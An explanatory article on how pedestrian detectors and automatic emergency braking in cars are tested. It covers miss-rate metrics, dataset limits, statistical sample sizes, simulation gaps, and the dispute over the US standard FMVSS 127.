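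Hardly anyone has measured how well detectors find disabled people. *Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* (2022) found that most, if not all, popular pedestrian datasets under-represent vulnerable road users, and most do not label them separately. Li and colleagues left disability out because labellers cannot reliably identify it from a car's camera. Wheelchairs are an exception because they are usually visible, but detectors may have trouble with people who use them. A seated person is shorter than a standing one, and the frame and wheels may cover the legs, which many detectors depend on.

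An overall miss rate will not reveal such a problem. If a test set of 10,000 people includes ten wheelchair users and the detector misses all ten, those misses add only 0.1 percentage points to its overall miss rate. A supplier that claims its system detects wheelchair users should be able to provide a separate miss rate for them and the number of wheelchair users in the test.

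## Measuring how often a detector misses people

To measure the miss rate for wheelchair users or any other group, a tester runs the detector on recorded images in which annotators have marked every pedestrian, and counts how many the detector misses. The tester has to decide which people count, label them, match the detector's boxes to the labels, choose a confidence threshold and report the results separately for each condition. Any of these choices can change the miss rate for the same detector, sometimes severalfold, so two miss rates are comparable only if both testers made the same choices.

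Such a test covers the detector and, if the images form a video, the tracker. Finding out whether the car then brakes requires tests of the whole vehicle.

### Deciding who counts, and labelling them

The rule for which people count towards the miss rate should depend on where the car will drive, and the tester should write it down before seeing any results. Fraunhofer suggests limits such as people between 50 and 250 cm tall, 3 to 50 m from the car and less than half hidden. These might suit a slow car on city streets, but they exclude everyone within 3 m of a parking car. They also exclude people at 62 m, the distance a car at 100 km/h needs to stop. Leaving these people out of the miss rate can make the detector look better than it is, so the tester should also report how many people the rule excluded, and why.

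Labellers then draw a box around each person to be counted. They should also record distance, light, posture, age group and how much of the body is visible, and give each person the same number in every image. They should not start from the detector's output, because a hurried labeller may overlook the same people the detector missed, leaving them out of the count.

Label errors limit what a test can prove. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, shows a scooter rider labelled as a pedestrian in EuroCity Persons, a large collection of European street images. If labellers overlook or mislabel one person in 200, a test that uses their labels cannot confirm a miss rate of one in 1,000.

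### Matching boxes to people

A detector's box hardly ever fits the labelled box exactly, so the tester needs a rule for when the two mark the same person. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the same overlap that non-maximum suppression uses in crowds. For a detected box *B* and a labelled box *G*:

IoU = area(*B* ∩ *G*) / area(*B* ∪ *G*)

For pedestrians, testers usually require an IoU of at least 0.5. Two boxes of equal size then match if one is shifted sideways by up to a third of its width. Under the EuroCity Persons rules, each labelled person can match only the highest-scoring box, and any further boxes on that person count as false positives. A labelled person with no matching box counts as a miss.

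This rule can record a miss even when the car had enough information to brake. Labels often cover the whole body, including hidden parts. If the detector draws a box around only the head and chest of the man behind the van, and that box covers 40% of the labeled one, the IoU is 0.4 and the test records both a miss and a false positive.

The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose a man stands 20 m from a camera mounted 1.3 m above the road, and the detector's box covers only the top 60% of his body. The IoU is 0.6, so the test counts him as detected. But software that estimates distance from where the bottom of the box meets the road would place him about 42 m away. An assessor should check the distance error as well as the match.

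Some datasets instead match detections to labels by their position on the ground. According to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), a detection in the nuScenes dataset counts as correct if its centre is within a set distance of the labelled centre, and the results are averaged over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. At the 4 m limit, a detection can count as correct even if it places a person on the pavement who is actually in the middle of the lane.

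### The usual scores

After matching, the tester has a number of true positives (*TP*), false positives (*FP*) and false negatives (*FN*), from which the basic scores follow:

recall = *TP* / (*TP* + *FN*)

miss rate = *FN* / (*TP* + *FN*) = 1 − recall

precision = *TP* / (*TP* + *FP*)

false positives per image (FPPI) = *FP* / number of images

Suppose 100 images contain 200 people. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector draws 180 boxes, of which 170 match a person. This gives a recall of 85%, a miss rate of 15%, a precision of 94% and an FPPI of 0.1. At a threshold of 0.3, it draws 230 boxes, of which 184 match, so the miss rate falls to 8%, but precision falls to 80% and FPPI rises to 0.46. Real detectors can be even more sensitive. In tests by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.25 roughly tripled the average miss rate.

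Researchers who compare detectors prefer a single number that does not depend on one threshold. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision *P* against recall *R* as the threshold falls:

AP = ∫₀¹ *P*(*R*) d*R*

Two detectors can both have an AP of 80% but find different shares of people, so AP does not measure the share of people found. One might find 80% of people without a single false positive and never find the rest at any threshold. Another might find everyone, with a precision of 80% at every level of recall.

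The usual summary for pedestrians is the log-average miss rate (LAMR). The tester sets the threshold so that FPPI equals each of nine values *f*, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1, and takes the geometric mean of the nine miss rates:

LAMR = exp[(1/9) Σ ln MR(*f*)]

If the miss rate falls in equal ratios from 30% at the strictest of these settings to 3% at the most lenient, the LAMR is 9.5%, less than a third of the miss rate at the strictest setting. Even that setting allows frequent false detections. At 20 images a second, an FPPI of 0.01 produces one every five seconds on average. A tracker removes many of these, but if a car needs a higher threshold, its miss rate will be at least as high as at the strictest of the nine points.

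For a safety claim, the tester should report the miss rate at the threshold the car will use. Engineers should choose that threshold on one set of recordings and fix it before testing on another, because tuning it on the test set makes the detector look better than it is. They also have to choose it again after retraining. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (*Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, 2025) trained four detector designs 11 times each. For each of the 44 detectors, they looked for the highest threshold that kept the number of nearby people missed to its minimum. That threshold varied greatly even among detectors of the same design. Seven of the 44 still missed at least one close, clearly visible person at a threshold of 0.01.

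### Datasets and current results

Most published miss rates come from a few datasets. The descriptions below cover five of them and draw on *SADet* (2020), *Density-based Object Detection in Crowded Scenes* (2025), *Scene Reconstruction as Mapping Priors for 3D Detection* (2026) and the datasets' scoring rules. Waymo and nuScenes include lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses.

| Dataset | Contents | People left out of the usual score |
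|---|---|---|
| Caltech | About 10 hours of 640 × 480 video | Under 50 pixels tall, or more than 35% hidden |
| CityPersons | 5,000 images of 2,048 × 1,024 pixels | Under 50 pixels tall, or more than 35% hidden |
| EuroCity Persons | 47,300 images from 31 cities, by day and night | Sitting, lying or behind glass |
| nuScenes | 1,000 scenes of 20 s from Boston and Singapore | More than 40 m away |
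| Waymo Open Dataset | 1,150 scenes of about 20 s | More than 75 m away, or without a single lidar point |

The last column matters more to an assessor than the size of the datasets. A detector could miss everyone lying on the road and still lead the EuroCity Persons ranking. Waymo's rule removes anyone the lidar failed to register, so the dataset cannot be used to test whether a camera would have found those people. LLVIP, recorded between 6 and 10 in the evening, adds darkness, but according to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, its people are all of medium size in the image, so it is a poor test of detecting someone far away or right in front of the car. *Occlusion-Aware Image and Video Perception for Vulnerable Road User Detection* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 96 studies and found the strongest evidence for pedestrians who remain partly visible, and much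 less on cyclists, riders and people who are fully hidden.

Detectors do very well on the easy cases. *From Handcrafted to Deep Features for Pedestrian Detection* (2020) described results on the Caltech benchmark as close to saturated, and *Localized Semantic Feature Mixers for Efficient Pedestrian Detection* (2023) reported the first detector to beat the benchmark's human baseline. But that comparison leaves out small and mostly hidden people, so it cannot show that a car detects pedestrians as well as a driver does.

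Detectors miss hidden people far more often. On EuroCity Persons' *Detection benchmark*, which no longer accepts entries, the best detector has a LAMR of 4.2% by day on the standard subset and 21.6% on occluded people. At night the figures are 6.6% and 23.1%. On KITTI, a dataset of German streets, the detector in *Occlusion for Free* (2026) missed 3% of fully visible pedestrians and 27% of largely occluded ones. Across these results, miss rates are 3.5 to 9 times as high for hidden people, but the figures should not be averaged because the detectors, datasets and definitions differ.

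In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector over the same nuScenes scenes. The camera detector found 42% of pedestrians, the lidar detector found 49%, and 37% were missed by both.

Part of the explanation is that Cao and colleagues counted many distant people. They labelled 187,544 objects, but only about 122,000 lie within the ranges that the official rules use. Their matching rule was also strict about position. It compared boxes seen from above and required an IoU above 0.3, so for someone occupying a square 0.7 m wide, an error of 0.4 m in distance counts as a miss. Within 10 m, the two detectors together missed only 5% of objects of all kinds. The 37% is therefore a poor estimate of how many people a car would fail to notice.

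On the Waymo dataset, *STELLAR* (2026) reports a pedestrian AP of 87.5% for people who are easier to detect and 81.4% for everyone with at least one lidar point. The second figure is 1.3 points higher than the best comparable system's. These results are weak evidence about cars that have only cameras, because STELLAR relies on lidar. In a smaller version of the network, adding cameras raised the overall score by less than one point.

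### When the misses fall on the same people

Suppose two detectors each find people in 90% of frames, and a tracker confirms a person after three detections in five frames. With the first detector, misses are independent, so each frame carries a fresh 10% chance of a miss whoever the person is. The tracker fails to confirm someone within five frames only if the detector finds them two times or fewer, and the probability of that is

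10 × 0.9² × 0.1³ + 5 × 0.9 × 0.1⁴ + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

or about 0.9% of people. The second detector finds nine people in ten in every frame and never finds the tenth. Its recall per frame is also 90%, but 10% of people are never confirmed, nearly 12 times as many. More frames help the first detector, which will usually find the remaining 0.9% a moment later. They do nothing for the second.

Real detectors fall somewhere between the two, and the causes of misses suggest that many are closer to the second. A child who is small in one image is still small in the next, and someone's legs can stay hidden behind a parked car for a second or more. In *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), a research lidar detector made three misses in 1.4 hours of driving data that counted as safety-relevant if the vehicle ahead was assumed to be standing still. The three misses totaled 17 frames, an average of more than a second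 each at the dataset's five frames a second.

The length of the gaps between detections can affect safety more than the share of frames with a detection. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car with imperfect detection following another vehicle. The share of runs without a collision rose as detection became more frequent, but levelled off at detection in about 75% of frames. Even with infrequent detection, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough.

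It is therefore better to measure misses per encounter, meaning one approach by the car to one person. The tester checks whether the system confirmed the person while the car could still stop, which in the earlier example meant at least 13.3 m away at 40 km/h. At that speed, a detector that first finds someone at 8 m counts as having missed them, even if it then tracks them perfectly and has high recall over the whole video.

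*GateTrace* (2026) counted events in a similar way, in videos of dense crowds filmed by fixed cameras. Three trackers that shared one detector recovered 206 to 208 of 210 crossings by clearly visible people, but only 70 to 84 of 180 by poorly visible people. Precision stayed above 90% throughout, so a tester looking only at precision would not have known that the trackers missed more than half of the crossings in the second group. The rates would not carry over to a car, because the videos showed crowds rather than driving scenes.

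Counting encounters shows how many people the system never confirms. To show which people those are, the tester should give separate miss rates by distance, light, weather, visible share of the body, posture and age, along with the number of people behind each rate. The tester should also report combinations of these conditions, because a detector may do acceptably on children and acceptably at night, yet fail on children at night. *The missing link* (2021) proposes using this kind of breakdown in the safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough. It first identifies which sequences of errors are hazardous, then connects the probability of each sequence to the errors in single frames, separately for each driving condition.

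### Weighting misses by danger

Even an encounter count treats someone on the far pavement like someone in front of the bumper. Safety-weighted metrics give each person *i* a weight *w*ᵢ that reflects the danger of missing them:

safety-weighted recall = Σ *w*ᵢ of people detected / Σ *w*ᵢ of all people

Suppose one person is in the car's path, with a weight of 1, and nine are on the pavement, with a weight of 0.05 each. A detector that misses only one of the ten has a recall of 90%, whichever person it misses. Its weighted recall is 97% if that person is on the pavement, but 31% if that person is in the car's path.

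Distance is the simplest basis for a weight, and Feifel and colleagues used it as a cut-off. They calculated that a car at 30 km/h on a slippery road needs about 22 m to stop, and scored the clearly visible people within that distance separately. They counted false positives only if they were unrelated to any pedestrian, and called these "ghost detections". The table gives the LAMR for each design, averaged over its 11 detectors.

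| Design | Standard subset | Nearby people, ghosts only |
|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1% | 1.6% |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0% | 2.2% |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6% | 1.9% |

The designs that ranked second and last on the standard score swapped places when scored on nearby people. The standard subset contains mostly distant people, so a developer who chooses a detector by its standard score is choosing mostly by how well it detects people far away. These designs date from 2022 or earlier, and some of the differences between them are within the margin of error, but the standard score has this problem whichever network is tested. However, the nearby group leaves out heavily hidden people, such as someone stepping out from behind a van.

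Distance alone gives a person walking away from the road the same weight as one about to cross. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) therefore combines three scores, for distance, for whether the paths collide, and for time to collision. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, convert time to collision (TTC, in seconds) into a criticality between 0 and 1:

*C* = 1 / (1 + e^(3(TTC − 2.5)))

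This gives 0.99 at 1 s, 0.5 at 2.5 s and 0.01 at 4 s. They multiply the result by the likely severity of the injury and give the worst case 16 times the usual weight in the total.

Time to collision suits vehicles better than people, who can start walking or turn in an instant. It is undefined for a man standing at the kerb until he steps off. *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) describes an alternative that works out everywhere a person and the car could reach within a given time and counts the person if the two areas meet. Gamerdinger and colleagues similarly give full criticality to any pedestrian closer to the car than the distance they would walk in four seconds at their current speed, but that distance is zero for someone standing still. An assessor should try a metric on a few such cases before relying on it.

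Gamerdinger and colleagues compared their safety metric with standard accuracy measures on 159 simulated crash scenarios. Recall averaged 95% and precision 99.6%, but the safety score for objects averaged 0.70 out of 1 and fell as low as 0.02. In one scenario, the system kept missing a vehicle on a collision course. The safety score dropped from 0.74 to 0.04 as that vehicle approached, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93.

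That comparison shows that a fatal miss can occur despite good averages, but not how often this happens. Gamerdinger and colleagues selected scenarios that end in a crash, and they used a statistical model of a sensor instead of a real detector. The crashes were also between vehicles. Weighting misses harshly, meanwhile, can make detectors harder to compare. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a metric, first published in 2020, that gives a whole KITTI scene a score of zero because the detector missed one cyclist. The zero is a clear warning, but a detector that missed three cyclists would get the same score.

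The most direct test is whether the miss would change what the car does. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) classifies missed detections as safe or unsafe by their consequences and scores only objects that affect the car's planned path. It also filters out occluded objects, so the score again excludes a person hidden behind a van.

Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, tested how image resolution affects braking with a real detector. They ran the detector on nuScenes images at low and high resolution, gave both sets of detections to the same simple braking controller, and compared each braking command with the one that the objects' true positions required. The higher resolution changed the braking error in only 273 of 3,376 frames. Among frames where both detection accuracy and braking changed, one improved while the other worsened in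 25% to 51%, depending on the accuracy measure. In one frame, the detector found a bus at high resolution that it had missed at low resolution, but the software misjudged the bus's position, and the car would have braked hard even though the bus was outside its path.

Their experiment covered all kinds of objects, judged one decision at a time and used a general-purpose detector that had not been retrained for driving, so a carmaker's system might show fewer reversals. Even so, a supplier should not present a gain in recall as proof of safer braking without also running the braking software. Results from plan-based metrics apply only to the detector and planner tested together, so the tester has to repeat the measurement whenever either changes. It therefore makes sense to report plain miss rates by condition next to any weighted score.

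### How many encounters a claim needs

If a detector misses nobody in a test, its true miss rate may still be above zero. Let *p* be the probability of a miss in one encounter. The probability of *n* independent encounters without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

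For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. A tester therefore needs 300 encounters without a miss to support a claim that the detector misses fewer than 1% of people, and 3,000 to support a claim of fewer than 0.1%. A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the 0.1% claim then needs 4,700 encounters.

The rule applies to each group separately. The main night dataset that Li and colleagues used contained 68 children, so even if a detector had found every one, the upper bound on its miss rate for children would have been 4.4%. A supplier who wants to show a miss rate below 1% for adults and children, by day and night, in dry weather and rain, has eight groups to test. Each group needs at least 300 encounters without a miss, or 2,400 in total. The 300 encounters with children on rainy nights are the hardest to collect by driving around.

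Public datasets are far too small to confirm very low error rates directly. *MTBF Model for AVs* estimates that a vehicle can make only about one severe perception error every 20,000 hours if it is to crash no more often than a human driver. Confirming that rate directly would take 60,000 hours without such an error. The nuScenes and Waymo datasets together last about 12 hours.

These numbers assume independent encounters, but consecutive video frames are not independent. At 20 frames a second, someone in view for five seconds appears in 100 frames with the same coat, height and background. If the detector finds them in one frame, it will probably find them in the next, so the second frame adds little information. A tester who films 30 people like this has 3,000 frames. If the detector never misses, 3/*n* seems to give a bound of 0.1%, but *n* should be the 30 encounters, which makes the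 bound about 10%.

Statisticians estimate the effective number of observations as

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *m* is the number of frames per person and *ρ* is the correlation between results for the same person. If *ρ* is 0.5, those 3,000 frames are worth about 59 independent ones. With no misses in the data, the tester cannot estimate *ρ* and should simply count people.

When a test contains misses, the tester can estimate the margin of error by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a random sample from the data, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the miss rate each time. Each draw must select a whole person or a whole scene rather than a single detection, because detections of the same person are not independent. *Occlusion for Free* resamples pedestrians, and its 26 detections of heavily occluded people at 5 to 10 m came from only 10 individuals. Cong and Luong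 resample whole scenes, which is safer still because people on the same street share the light, the weather and the dirt on the lens.

### Simulated streets and synthetic images

A simulator can repeat a scene that would be too dangerous to stage with real children, such as a child running in front of a car on a rainy night, as often as a tester likes, changing only the child's height or the colour of a coat. In a closed-loop simulation, braking also changes what the camera would see next, so the tester can follow a late detection through to a collision or a stop. Recorded footage does not allow this, because the next image is the same whether or not the software brakes. The software may run entirely on a computer, on the car's real control unit, or in a real car that receives simulated pedestrians.

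Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, write that a simulator that is easier than reality hides failures and creates false confidence, while one that is unrealistic in other ways produces failures that never occur on the road and waste engineers' time. They cite evidence that failures found in simulation carry over only partly to physical vehicles, and that different simulators can give different results for the same driver assistance system.

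The review covers 235 studies of this gap. Three quarters try to reduce it, mostly by making scenes, road users or sensor images more realistic. Only 61 report more than one kind of measure, such as how well the images match and how the car behaves, so it is unclear which differences change a test's outcome. Making an image more lifelike may not affect the detector, while an error in headlight glare that no viewer would notice might determine whether it finds a person.

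Much of the evidence on synthetic images comes from using them to train detectors. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026), a review, reports that detectors trained on synthetic images often perform significantly worse on real ones. In *UnrealEvent* (2026), a detector trained only on simulated data failed almost completely on real traffic. Every simulated pedestrian had the same body and default appearance, so the network never learned how much real people vary. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) found a similar drop with data from the CARLA simulator, and performance improved nearly linearly as the share of real training data rose. Both experiments used event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of whole images, so the size of the drop may differ for ordinary cameras.

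More realistic simulated pedestrians do not necessarily solve the problem. *BodyBridge* (2026) altered simulated pedestrians to look like photographs, added them to real training images and tested the detectors on real street images from KITTI. It reports losses in accuracy compared with training on the real images alone. This evidence is indirect, because a detector trained on real people might still behave normally when shown simulated ones. But if simulated people differ enough from real ones to make training less effective, a tester cannot assume that a detector will miss both equally often.

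A direct way to check a simulator is to run the same encounters on a track and in the simulator, then compare the results one by one. Suppose a team stages 100 encounters on a track and recreates each in a simulator. The system misses the dummy in 10 encounters on the track and 10 in the simulator, so both miss rates are 10%. But if only four encounters are missed in both, the simulator failed to reproduce six real misses and produced six that didn't happen on the track. Its miss rate looks accurate because these errors cancel out, and they may not cancel in the next set of scenarios.

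A team that has made this comparison can use simulation to search thousands of variations for likely failures, then repeat the worst ones on a track. It should not count simulated encounters toward *n* in the 3/*n* rule, because a million of them without a miss would put the miss rate below three in a million only for simulated people.

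## Testing pedestrian braking on a track

To confirm the worst cases from a simulation, testers need a complete car, a mannequin and a closed track. If any step between the camera image and braking fails, the car may hit the mannequin, but testers can stand it back up and repeat the same test.

### How a test is run

Under the current US standard for emergency braking, FMVSS 127 (eCFR, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*), testers place an adult mannequin 4 m to the right of the path of the car's center. A moving carrier takes it across the road at 5 km/h with its legs swinging. The testers time its start so that, if the car did not brake, a chosen point on the car's front would hit the mannequin. The standard defines that point by the overlap, the share of the car's width that the mannequin has crossed at impact. At 50% overlap, the middle of the bumper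 would hit it.

A low overlap is harder for the car because the mannequin enters its path later. A car 1.8 m wide, travelling at 60 km/h and braking at 8 m/s², must begin braking about 1.0 s before the expected impact to stop in time. With a 25% overlap, the mannequin enters the car's path only 0.3 s before impact, so the software has to brake while the mannequin is still a metre outside that path.

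The driver must keep the speed within 1.6 km/h of the target and stay within 0.3 m of the intended line from 4 s before the expected impact, when a car at 60 km/h is 67 m away. Once the car warns or brakes, the driver releases the accelerator within half a second and does not press the brake pedal. To pass, the car must warn the driver and not touch the mannequin.

Daylight tests require at least 2,000 lux at the road surface, and dark tests allow at most 0.2 lux, a hundredth of the level that US guidance recommends for crosswalks. Testers do separate dark runs with low beams and high beams.

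FMVSS 127 does not set the number of runs, but a car must pass every run that NHTSA makes. AAA made five runs per car and condition, and Kidd and Spivey made up to six. By the formula used earlier for encounters, a car that avoids the mannequin in all five runs could still hit it up to 45% of the time if testing continued.

### Four protocols compared

FMVSS 127 and UN Regulation 152 are legal requirements. Where the UN regulation applies, as in the European Union and Japan, an authority must approve each type of car before sale. In the United States, carmakers certify their own cars, and NHTSA can test them afterwards. Euro NCAP and IIHS only publish ratings, so a car that does badly can stay on sale.

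| | FMVSS 127 | UN Regulation 152 | Euro NCAP (2026) | IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Adult crossing from either side, standing in the lane or walking along it; child crossing | Child crossing | Adults and children crossing; adults walking along the lane; people crossing as the car turns | Adult or child crossing; adult in the lane with their back to the car |
| Car's speed | 10–60 km/h for crossing adults, 10–50 for the child, 10–55 for standing adults, 10–65 for adults walking along the lane | 20–60 km/h | Mostly 10–60 km/h | 20 and 40 km/h for crossings, 40 and 60 in the lane |
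| Darkness | Adults only | No | Some scenarios | Adults only |
| Child target | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Target behind parked cars | Child only | No | Child only | Child only |
| Contact allowed | No | Only at higher speeds, and only if the car has slowed enough | Yes, but it can cost points | Yes, but it costs points |

*FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, a guide from the test-equipment supplier 4activeSystems, contrasts the US standard, which has higher test speeds and bans contact, with the UN and Euro NCAP protocols. For pedestrians, the top speeds differ only slightly. The ban on contact matters more, because a car that brakes from 60 km/h and hits the mannequin at 15 km/h fails the US test, but can still earn credit in a rating for having slowed.

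The US standard has six pedestrian scenarios. Some are tested by day, on low beams and on high beams, which makes twelve combinations of scenario and lighting. NHTSA may choose any speed within each specified range, so a carmaker cannot rely on tuning the car to a few fixed speeds.

### What repeated tests have shown

In 2019, AAA tested pedestrian braking on a Chevrolet Malibu, a Honda Accord, a Tesla Model 3 and a Toyota Camry. By day at 20 mph (32 km/h), the four cars avoided an adult mannequin crossing the road in 40% of runs. They hit a child mannequin that darted from between two parked cars in 89% of runs, and they hit an adult mannequin every time they met it just after a right turn. At night they hit the mannequin in all 16 runs.

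In AAA's 2025 study, newer versions of the same models avoided the mannequin in 12 of 20 night runs at 25 mph (40 km/h). Chance is very unlikely to explain that improvement, but five runs per car are too few to rank the models.

NHTSA's own tests also showed progress. No car met all the requirements in 2020, but NHTSA (2024) reports that in 2023 one car, which cost less than the average new car, avoided contact in every pedestrian test and in all but three of the tests with a vehicle ahead.

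Pedestrian braking systems still do worse at night. For Teledyne FLIR's *FMVSS No. 127 Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Test Report*, VSI Labs ran the standard's pedestrian tests on several 2024 production cars. All of them passed by day, but none passed every test at night. A prototype with a thermal camera passed them all. Teledyne FLIR sells thermal cameras, so it has an interest in that result, but the production cars' poorer results at night are consistent with AAA's findings.

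These comparisons are possible only because each car was tested with the same target in the same way. A carmaker can also repeat a standard test after a software update, and if a car that used to stop now hits the mannequin, the carmaker would suspect the update first. Encounters with pedestrians in traffic vary too much for either comparison.

Published ratings also put pressure on manufacturers. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) says current systems can typically detect pedestrians, and partly credits the institute's pedestrian test. IIHS introduced that test in 2019 and later extended it to darkness. IIHS is judging its own work, but the main alternative explanation, a voluntary commitment made by 20 carmakers in 2016, is weak. The carmakers agreed to fit emergency braking that could slow a car by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or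 by 5 mph in both. Both tests were against another vehicle, so the commitment gave carmakers no reason to add pedestrian detection.

### The dispute over the US standard

Congress ordered a braking standard in 2021, and NHTSA issued FMVSS 127 in May 2024. NHTSA projected that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year, counting collisions between vehicles as well as those with pedestrians. Toyota, Volkswagen and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, petitioned for changes. NHTSA granted a few and rejected the rest in November 2024.

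Much of the argument is over whether cars can avoid contact every time. The Alliance pointed out that in NHTSA's tests, cars failed more than a quarter of pedestrian runs even at 16 km/h, and none passed every run at 65 km/h in the dark. It argued that one car's success in some runs did not show that a whole fleet could comply. NHTSA replied that the law lets it require technology that carmakers have yet to develop, and that the successful car had not been built to meet the standard. IIHS supported the agency, commenting that some systems already avoided every collision in tests like the proposed ones. It also found that the share of cars avoiding a stationary vehicle in every run at 70 km/h rose from 10% to 56% between the 2023 and 2024 model years, but this progress was in braking for vehicles, which are much larger targets than people.

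The Alliance also argued that results vary from run to run for reasons outside a carmaker's control. According to its figures, a road's friction coefficient falls from about 0.98 at 2 °C to 0.92 at 50 °C. If friction alone limits braking, a car stopping from 60 km/h needs nearly a metre more at the higher temperature. A car that would only just stop in time at 2 °C would therefore hit the mannequin at about 15 km/h at 50 °C. NHTSA replied that its test conditions, including the temperature range, largely match those of existing standards, under which such effects had proved manageable. It expected little variation between cars designed to meet the rule, depending on the margins their makers chose.

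Petitioners therefore asked for repeat runs, for example a pass for five successes in seven. If runs are independent, a car that avoids the mannequin in 90% of them would pass the five-in-seven rule 97% of the time, but would avoid the mannequin in all seven runs only 48% of the time. But a car that avoids it in only 70% of runs would still pass the looser rule 65% of the time. NHTSA refused, saying that its older brake standard allows repeats because human test drivers vary in how they press the pedal, whereas here the car brakes itself. The stricter rule also makes sense because a car on the road has only one chance to avoid a pedestrian.

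The Alliance was clearly right about one test, in which a child mannequin walks out from behind two parked cars as the test car approaches at up to 50 km/h. The Alliance calculated that a narrow car would have about 0.35 s to detect the child and begin braking, and only 0.15 s if the permitted positioning errors added up in the worst way. A camera taking 20 images a second would capture seven images in 0.35 s and three in 0.15 s. NHTSA confirmed the problem and moved the parked cars to at least 2.2 m from the test car's intended centre line, which leaves about 0.65 s by the same calculation.

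Toyota and Volkswagen asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h, partly to limit false braking. But a car braking at 8 m/s² needs only half a metre to slow from 10 km/h to a stop. At 60 km/h, braking 0.03 s earlier would provide that half metre, so the allowance seems unlikely to prevent much false braking. It would be more useful as a margin for variation in friction. NHTSA estimated that allowing such contact would lead to an additional 2,192 minor injuries, 31 moderate injuries, three serious injuries and one death each year. Even at impact speeds below 5 mph (8 km/h), it estimated a 75% chance of a minor injury.

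The broader concern about false braking is better founded. Volkswagen argued that cars would brake for people who were about to stop by themselves. The 25% overlap test shows how this could happen, because a person a metre outside the car's path can still stop in a single step. The Alliance added that a human driver following the car could not react within 0.35 s. NHTSA replied that this argument described the danger of a false stop but did not show that the standard would make false stops more common.

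No one has the data to settle that, so NHTSA's cost-benefit analysis assumed that false braking would stay as frequent as in current cars. The agency estimated the benefits at 17 to 21 times the costs and argued that an increase in false braking was therefore unlikely to change the outcome. On those figures, extra rear-end collisions would have to cancel about 94% of the benefits before the costs exceeded the rest.

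FMVSS 127 includes two tests for false braking, both by day at 80 km/h. In one the car drives over a steel plate, and in the other it passes between two parked vehicles. In both, automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) to any braking by the driver. Neither test includes a poster, a shadow or anything else that looks like a person. A carmaker could therefore lower the detection threshold for pedestrians until the car passed the mannequin tests, and the false-braking tests might not reveal the resulting false braking. NHTSA acknowledges that the two tests are not comprehensive and relies on its power to order recalls to address problems they miss.

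Carmakers also wanted to let drivers switch off emergency braking, as UN Regulation 152 allows. Volkswagen submitted data from more than 30,000 cars in Europe, whose drivers had switched it off in fewer than 0.005% of 12 million trips. NHTSA was not persuaded that American drivers would behave the same way.

The Alliance said that NHTSA had not fully counted the cost of compliance. NHTSA disagreed and cited the low price of the car that did best in 2023. That price is good evidence that the hardware need not be expensive, but it doesn't show how much other carmakers would have to spend on redesign and testing.

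The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025) took the dispute to a federal appeals court in Washington on 17 January 2025. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), the court paused the case that February at the government's request, and the case was still on hold in April 2026. By then, the government had told the court that it was preparing to amend the rule.

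On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline from September 2029 to September 2031 for major carmakers, and from 2030 to 2032 for small ones. It said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected" and that, in preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The announcement gives no figures from those tests. The proposal would also clarify how far a car's speed may vary during a test and add a procedure for checking that the system reports its own malfunctions. The public has 60 days from official publication to comment, and the 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA makes the change final.

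Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary because the 2024 rule gave carmakers more than five years to comply and 90% of new cars have some form of emergency braking. The 90% figure is weak evidence that carmakers can meet the rule, because a system can count as emergency braking and still fail at night. NHTSA's evidence suggests that meeting the rule is a real problem in the dark but less of one by day, when the production cars Teledyne FLIR tested passed every pedestrian test. An earlier deadline for the daytime tests would have been a reasonable compromise.

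The delay would probably lead to fewer additional deaths than the 720 calculated by doubling NHTSA's annual estimate. The agency compared a fully compliant fleet with the average performance of the cars it had tested, but many cars will improve before 2031 without the rule.

### What a pass leaves open

eCFR's text limits the US tests to favourable conditions. The road is dry, smooth and straight, and the sensors and windscreen are clean. Technicians have aimed the headlights as the manufacturer instructs. Testers do not drive in rain or fog, or towards a low sun, and they keep other objects at least 7.4 m from the car's path unless the scenario calls for them. The standard does require a car to warn its driver when something blocks a sensor, but a pass in the braking tests is no evidence of how well it brakes with a dirty one.

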